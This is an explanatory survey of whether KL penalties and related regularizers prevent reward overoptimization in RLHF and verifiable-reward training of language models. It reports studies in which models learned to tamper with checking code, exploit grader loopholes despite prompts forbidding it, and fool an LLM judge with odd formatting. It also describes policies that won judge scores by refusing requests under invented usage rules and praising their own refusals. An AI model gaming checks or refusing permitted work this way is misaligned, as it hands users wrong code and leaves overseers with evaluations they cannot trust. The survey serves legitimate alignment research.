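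*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and gave language models only numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes pushed its level up or down. It earned one point per unit consumed. Whenever its level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. The model saw its rewards and past actions in its prompt but was not trained on the rewards. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, mostly stayed near a single target.

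With two independent targets, both models sometimes started well and then drove one level up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units in a single step near the end and finished almost 11,000 above its target of 100. That step earned 325 points for consumption and lost nearly 110,000 for the excess, so the model was not exploiting the reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may have been copying patterns in their earlier actions or falling back on a habit of maximizing.

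The models had similar trouble with diminishing returns, which resemble a saturating transform. They could divide ten units per step between two goals, and each unit added to a goal earned less as that goal's total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same goal for the last 90 steps, although by the end a unit given to the other goal would have earned about seven times as much. A hint in the prompt about balancing the goals improved performance, but the failures still occurred.

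## How well does a KL penalty protect against a flawed reward model?

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its base policy, whereas a cap changes the reward without restricting that movement. A strong enough penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether it achieves anything that stopping training earlier would not. Theory also shows that a policy can have a small KL divergence from its base policy and still exploit the reward.

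### From human preferences to a penalized objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a base policy, which is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that a person will prefer the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

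The reward model learns mostly from answers that resemble the base policy's. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to the base policy that the scores remain reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually scores the finished answer, while the penalty applies to each token. The penalty for a token is about β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the new policy and the base policy, so many small changes can add up to a large penalty.

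The penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer y the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. To see why, rewrite the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

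Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. The good answer has a base probability of 0.5 and a reward of 2, and the poor one has a base probability of 0.499 and a reward of 0. The proxy reward equals the true reward for both. The third answer is a hack with a base probability of 0.001, a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of −10.

| β | Good | Poor | Hack | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
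|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 72.9% | 26.7% | 0.4% | 0.11 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 0.34 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 88.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 0.90 | 2.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 5.60 | 3.71 | −8.28 |

As β falls, the policy first shifts from the poor answer to the good one, and the true reward rises. As β falls further, the policy shifts to the hack. At β = 0.5 the policy is already reward hacking in the strict sense, although it gives the good answer more often than at any other setting in the table.

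The hack starts out 500 times less likely than the good answer. Its score is 2 points higher, so the penalized solution multiplies its odds relative to the good answer by e^(2/β). The hack becomes the likelier answer once β falls below 2/ln 500, or about 0.32. If the hack were a thousand times rarer, that threshold would fall only to 0.15, because it depends on the logarithm of the hack's rarity. At β = 0.25, the hack is 856 times as likely as under the base policy.

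### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of this effect in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which they held back for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of experiments, so the other PPO curves show what happens when nothing explicitly keeps the policy near its starting point.

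Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - b\ln d).$$

The constants α and b depend on the proxy and on the method. (The paper calls b "β", renamed here to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and it held when they tested it at 60,000 answers, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

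Under these formulas, best-of-n reaches its peak at d = α/(2b) and loses its entire gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 3 nats (the best of about 54 answers), the gain would be gone at 12 nats (the best of about 440,000). The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gold reward falls slowly near the peak, so a developer who slightly misses the best stopping point loses little.

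Gao and colleagues associate the two constants with different kinds of error. Random noise in the scores affects α by making the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward. In their model, quality is normally distributed, and noise that is also normally distributed and independent of quality could never make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and most of b, to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within the range of lengths in the training data but not beyond it.

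As reward models grew, b fell smoothly, so policies could gain more from larger models before the decline. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size. More preference data also helped, but only after about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much new data helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times did not help.

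The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This comparison included only two policy sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, so a budget of 10 nats is not equally safe under both. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

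### How large should the KL budget be?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. They model an answer's quality as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy's expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Both limits follow from how far the best of N normal draws with standard deviation σ lies above the mean, which is about σ√(2 ln N) on average. A budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't identify the best of any larger set.

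The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one lets the policy pursue differences in score that the data cannot support. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the budget only from about 7 nats to 13, and the maximum gain by about 37%.

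In their experiments, the highest gold reward rose almost exactly in proportion to the square root of ln M, whether they used best-of-n or reweighted 8,192 sampled answers by e^(r/β), the exact solution above. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse, but for the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fit almost as well. They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning, which uses KL less efficiently, so the formula is a better guide to how a KL budget should grow than to its size in nats.

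### Is the penalty just early stopping?

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, it did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Policies with different penalties moved along the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on it, much like ending training early. A penalty of the right strength can therefore prevent the fall in gold reward, but it doesn't raise the peak. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at each KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

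The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). It also points out that PPO limits each update, which slows the policy's drift from the base policy even without a KL penalty.

Some newer experiments also found limits to the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. When policies were optimized against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the gold judge's scores showed the familiar rise and fall. A KL penalty did not improve the results, so the main experiments left it out. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near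 its starting point. Their alternative, which restrains the policy only where the reward model's training data gives no support, avoided the decline when the policy moved farther away.

The clearest evidence that a KL penalty is more than a form of early stopping comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They stopped every run early, and adding a KL penalty still improved the results for all three sizes of Qwen 2.5 model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the training preferences, preferred the model's answers to reference answers.

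| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Part of the penalty's advantage could be luck, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, while a run without a penalty has no strength to tune. But the gaps are large, and the smallest model gained nothing without a penalty.

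A difference in the training algorithms may explain the conflict. PPO and the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used both clip each update to keep the policy close to a recent version. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, which leaves their algorithm without this limit. A KL penalty may help most when nothing else limits the policy's updates. No one has tested this, and the studies differ in many other ways.

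The last two rows of the table also count against the idea that distance alone determines the gold reward. Reference resets periodically replace the base policy in the penalty with the current policy. In theory, several resets lead to the same best policy as a single, weaker penalty. But resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched that result. Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and discourages solutions where a small change in the policy would change the proxy reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model is more likely to be wrong at such narrow peaks, but they concede that the method could also favor a broad peak that is wrong.

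Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), agrees with them, and not with Gao and colleagues, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, accept that KL penalties reduce reward hacking but object that restricting the probability of every token also blocks useful changes. Their alternative penalizes an answer only if the reward model's internal representation of it is far from those of the base policy's answers.

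A rising gold score does not always mean that the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring, and these policies earned very high gold scores, so by the usual measure there was no overoptimization. They earned those scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where a small Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

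### Overoptimization without a reward model

Developers can skip the separate reward model by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the remaining term into the preference formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. β still controls how far the policy moves, but training no longer generates new answers that a reward model could score wrongly.

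Direct alignment methods such as DPO still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d did about as well.

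The smallest model moved furthest from its base policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, whose loss function targets a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size barely mattered, because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model, and small reward models did badly in both studies.

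Neither of the usual warning signs, the training loss and the model's accuracy at predicting preferences, tracked the quality of its answers. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of DPO, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Repeated rounds

If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that dividing the distance d equally among k such rounds would raise the final gold reward by b·d·ln k over a single round, if the constants stay the same. Each extra round would add less than the one before.

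In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Improvement leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

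The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 nats was penalized just 0.02 points of reward. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the new data. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a mixed sample of the same size, also helped considerably, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

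The best results came from restarting from the base policy in every round. Continuing each round from where the last one stopped, as Gao's prediction assumes, gave the worst results. After the policy overoptimized again in the second round, its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of randomness, which left later training with little variety to select from. A better reward model therefore can't be relied on to repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

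### Rewards with heavy tails

The three-answer example shows that a penalty can fail if it is too weak. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with some kinds of error, no positive penalty is strong enough. This happens when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

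A policy can then follow the base policy almost all the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. If it earns a reward of at least t with probability 1/t, this adds at least about 1 to its average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such answers are under the base policy.

| t | KL if the base probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the base probability is e^(−t) (light tail) |
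|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the cost of an extra point of reward shrinks toward zero, so by scaling this up a policy can earn any average reward at any KL divergence above zero. In terms of the exact solution, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. (KL divergence is unusually lenient here. The χ² divergence of the heavy-tailed policy at t = 1,000 would be about 1,000.)

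If the errors have a heavy tail but the true reward doesn't, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, while its true reward stays almost the same as the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the theorem doesn't imply that such a policy does much harm. Training may not find such a policy, since other policies also earn high penalized reward.

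They also prove that if the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward indefinitely, without overoptimization.

Real reward models seem to meet neither set of conditions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The best string they found in a search for exceptionally high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 points of reward.

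That evidence covers two small models and a limited search. A reward model with a finite input length has a highest possible score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The problem can still arise if they behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach. Capping the reward rules the problem out directly.

The reassuring theorem does not apply because the reward model's errors are not independent of answer quality. If they were, light-tailed errors would rule out overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that high-error answers tend to be bad. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be harmful. For example, if the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but erratic about mediocre ones, nearly all the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it happened to overrate.

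### When the base policy is an imitation

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model of human behavior, which can differ from what humans actually do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this difference can remove most of the protection. Suppose people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the training data can't rule it out. A policy that takes the action half the time has a KL divergence of only 2.8 nats from the model, even though its divergence from people's actual behavior is infinite.

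Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data so far, and some event that has never happened.
2. Form a new hypothesis under which people behave exactly as before until the event occurs, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward.
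3. The new hypothesis fits the data equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. Its program is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe, so the imitator must take it seriously.
4. Once the event occurs, the agent can follow the new hypothesis. The KL cost is limited by the extra program length, however long the agent continues.

For instance, if the extra code is 20 bits long, the new hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the old one. The agent can then switch to it with a KL divergence of about 14 nats, even if no person would ever behave that way.

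More training data hardly helps, because the bound depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of the simplest events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

No real system meets these assumptions exactly. The ideal imitator can't be computed, and the agent must be capable enough to find a near-optimal policy. The theorem also matters only if near-optimal behavior is bad, which depends on the flaw in the reward. The ideal imitator still gives some probability to simple behavior that people wouldn't show, and it is an open question whether ordinary language models share this weakness.

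Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. A fixed KL penalty was either too weak once the agent found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the agent never learned. The researchers therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

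With 20 nats of KL divergence from the base policy, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation consists of silence, Mixtral predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher produced this silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unmodified base policy better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

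A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior that the base policy shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss the change in behavior.

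The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhelpful behavior with only a small KL penalty. Silence happened to be both simple and the highest-reward behavior in this experiment, but the experiment doesn't show that the highest-reward behavior will usually be simple. The theorem's most worrying conclusion depends on that assumption.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, so an action that people never take also gets zero, provided the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones. Under the same condition, an agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitator also stays within 10 nats of the people. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. In theory, it asks less often over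 time. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model, and when a mistake could be catastrophic, they hesitate to recommend approximating it with a group of models.

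## Does a KL penalty stop cheating on coding and mathematics tasks?

A KL penalty can stop cheating, but in the clearest published test it also prevented most of the improvement that training was meant to bring. Many developers have dropped the penalty for coding and mathematics tasks, and researchers are testing other restraints that let the policy change more.

Coding and mathematics differ from open-ended conversation because a program can check the result. Developers run the model's code against tests, or compare its final number with an answer key, and reward the model for passing. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

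### A loophole instead of a drifting score

A learned reward model is slightly wrong about nearly every answer, and more so about unfamiliar ones, whereas an automatic checker is right about most answers, even unusual ones, but completely wrong about a few. Wang and colleagues point out that such a checker usually rewards the final result regardless of how the model got there. Its typical flaw is therefore a loophole that lets the model pass without doing the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) counts it as reward hacking when the share of answers that pass rises while the share that are correct falls.

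In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle with such a loophole. The model writes a short program that should combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also tamper with the code that checks the answer. The experimenters can measure the true reward exactly because they can always test the answer against the original puzzle.

Six of the eight models the researchers trained never learned to cheat and instead got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned these resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. The models still hardly cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most of them learned to cheat within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in more than 96% of its answers. As cheating increased, the true reward leveled off in some models and fell in others.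 The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries, so an exploit that the model never tries in training does no harm. If the model tries an exploit on a problem where all its honest attempts fail, the exploit is the only answer that earns a reward. If the same exploit works on every problem, each success also makes the model more likely to use it on the others.

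The results depended heavily on the starting policy. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating and a true reward of about 0.78, higher than with any of the countermeasures they applied during training.

### What the penalty does in theory

As with reward models, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's base probability by e^(r/β). A checker gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, so honest solutions and exploits get the same multiplier. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) conclude in *Wrong the Same Way* that, for any one problem, the share of exploits among accepted answers stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β.

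Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and uses an exploit 1% of the time. On a harder problem, it never finds a solution but still uses the exploit 1% of the time. Passing earns 1 point.

| β | Solves the first problem | Exploits the first | Fails the first | Exploits the harder one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 39.9% | 2.0% | 58.1% | 2.7% |
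| 0.5 | 63.1% | 3.2% | 33.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 92.9% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Weakening the KL penalty increases cheating, but the cheating replaces failures, not correct solutions. The ideal policy's true reward therefore never falls, so there is no Goodhart effect. In the three-answer example for reward models, by contrast, the hack scored higher than the good answer and displaced it. Here, a stronger penalty reduces both exploits and honest solutions, and it cannot favor honest solutions over exploits.

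Real training can do worse than this, because all problems share one set of network parameters. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a tiny network that multiplied single digits, where they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others all the problems had the same one.

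Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the same answer was penalized on the other 63 problems. When one wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16%, and true accuracy reached only 84%, compared with 97% in the first case. One bad run out of ten accounts for much of that 16%, and the median was 11%. But with the learning rate tripled, the share rose by about 60 percentage points on average, and it rose in all ten runs. When each problem had its own parameters, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

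A flaw in a test program is dangerous when a model can exploit it on every problem, and it often can. Li and colleagues therefore advise first fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across problems. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies that differed by as much as 38 points.

### Why developers dropped the penalty

The KL penalty was originally meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. That matters much less when a correct answer still passes the check after the policy has moved a long way. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert writes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and that reasoning recipes often dropped the penalty to help the models learn more.

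Ackermann and colleagues list Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 as models trained without the KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 also removed it, "to accelerate RL improvement". The record on Moonshot's Kimi models is less clear. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability, while Lambert says the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty.

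Lambert was also involved in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its coefficient to zero. Lambert gives no cheating rates for this comparison.

These recipes still limit the policy in another way. In long tasks with many tool calls, the policy that generated the answers can differ from the one being trained, which makes the updates unreliable. Several recent recipes therefore exclude tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. This limits the size of each update, but not how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates.

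### A penalty that stopped the cheating and most of the learning

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using a grader with a loophole that let a wrong solution earn full reward. They measured cheating, and used separate tests to measure true accuracy. During training, the system prompt cast the model as a programmer. They evaluated the model under that prompt and three others, one of which explicitly prohibited cheating.

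Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage that were wrong and used the loophole.

| Method | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | "Helpful" prompt | Prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 38.0 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 39.3 / 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 / 49.8 | 43.3 / 41.8 | 43.3 / 54.7 | 44.0 / 53.6 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 40.7 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 0.0 | 38.9 / 0.0 | 39.6 / 0.0 |
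| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2 / 0.2 | 45.1 / 0.0 | 42.7 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 |

Without a penalty, the model cheated on about half the problems, even when its instructions forbade it. The KL penalty eliminated the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Averaged over the four prompts, training raised accuracy by 4.5 points without the penalty and 0.8 points with it.

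The model without a penalty was not reward hacking in the strict sense, because its accuracy never fell below the base policy's. Under three of the prompts, at least 95% of its answers either solved the problem or exploited the grader. As in the theoretical example, the exploits mostly replaced failed answers. This is still harmful, because a user would receive wrong code that appears to pass.

I think the penalty worked so well mainly because it slowed training, so the model neither found the exploit nor learned much programming in the time available. If passing earns 1 point, training to convergence with a coefficient of 0.05 should multiply the odds of an accepted answer by e^20, or about 485 million. On a problem the model can't solve, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million should then end up in 99.8% of answers. These figures are rough because GRPO rescales rewards. Correct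 solutions should also have become far more common, but they did not. If slow training is the explanation, a longer run might produce more exploits and more correct solutions.

If a KL penalty works by delaying the discovery of an exploit, it can't do much once the model knows the exploit. That would also fit a result from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which told open models about loopholes in coding tasks. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning reflected the cheating less often.

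Persona-preserving regularization (PPR), the alternative that Zhao and colleagues propose, applies the KL penalty under a different prompt from the one used for the task. The model trains on programming under the programmer prompt. It also answers with no system prompt, and the penalty applies only to how far those answers move from the original model's:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the task} + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\ \text{with no system prompt}.$$

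PPR is based on the idea that a model's default character influences its behavior under every prompt, so preserving that character should discourage cheating in general while still letting the model learn the task. With the same weight of 0.05, PPR kept the accuracy gain and held cheating to 0.2% or less.

The evidence that PPR gives higher accuracy than the ordinary penalty is modest. It was ahead under all four prompts, but by only 3 to 5 points, about the size of the variation that Zhao and colleagues report. They also compare the two methods at only one weight. Because PPR leaves the policy unrestricted on the task prompt, the same weight probably restrains it less, and a weaker ordinary penalty might also have kept more of the gain.

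PPR does not stop a model from learning to cheat if the model is trained directly on examples of cheating. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on such examples, PPR cut the cheating rate under other prompts from about 70% to 11%, but the rate under the training prompt was 74%. They suggest that PPR worked better in reinforcement learning because the model had to discover the exploit itself, and PPR made that less likely.

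### Avoiding sharp peaks

Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues use instead of a KL penalty, penalizes steepness:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy reward}] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla J\big\|^2.$$

J is the expected proxy reward, and its gradient ∇J shows how fast J changes as each of the network's parameters changes. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update works as follows:

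1. Training computes the gradient on a batch of answers, as usual.
2. It moves the parameters a tiny distance along the gradient and computes the gradient again on the same answers.
3. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing. Training uses this to steer the update toward flatter regions.

In one experiment, computing the second gradient raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

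The method relies on the idea that similar answers should deserve similar true rewards, so if a tiny change in an answer makes the proxy reward jump, the proxy is probably wrong about one of the two versions. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics may violate the second assumption, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

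The same idea explains why it helps to reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues followed a 1-billion-parameter model through several resets on a summarization task. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward leveled off, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current answers shrank. The next round started where the reward model was more accurate. Resetting as soon as the reward stops rising would miss most of this benefit.

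Resets raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 68.5% to 76.4% and that of a small Qwen model from 54.1% to 70.2%, but did not improve a larger Qwen model. Resets also made little difference to DPO, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to avoid.

In RLHF, gradient regularization had its largest advantage over a KL penalty when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model tested, resets did slightly better.

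The mathematics experiments compared two kinds of checker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One was a rule that checked the final answer against the key and also rewarded correct formatting. The other was a small language model that was given the true answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 model.

| Training method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Model judge, 0.5 billion | Model judge, 1.5 billion |
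|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The rule left little to exploit, and the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model engaged in reward hacking in the strict sense: it learned to confuse the judge by using odd formatting, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented that drop.

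The rule is close to the true reward, so the unpenalized runs that used it can serve as a ceiling. When trained with the judge, the larger model achieved about 51% of the ceiling's gain with a KL penalty and 86% with gradient regularization. The smaller model achieved 43% and 77%. The larger model's results come from single runs, and some of the gain in every column probably comes from learning the required answer format rather than from better mathematics.

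Ackermann and colleagues also report hacking of a purely rule-based reward. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a model trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest fifth of the questions after the first 250 steps, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Both changes are small, and "reward hacking" seems the wrong name for the decline, because the model still had to answer correctly to earn the reward for correctness.

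### Restricting the direction of updates

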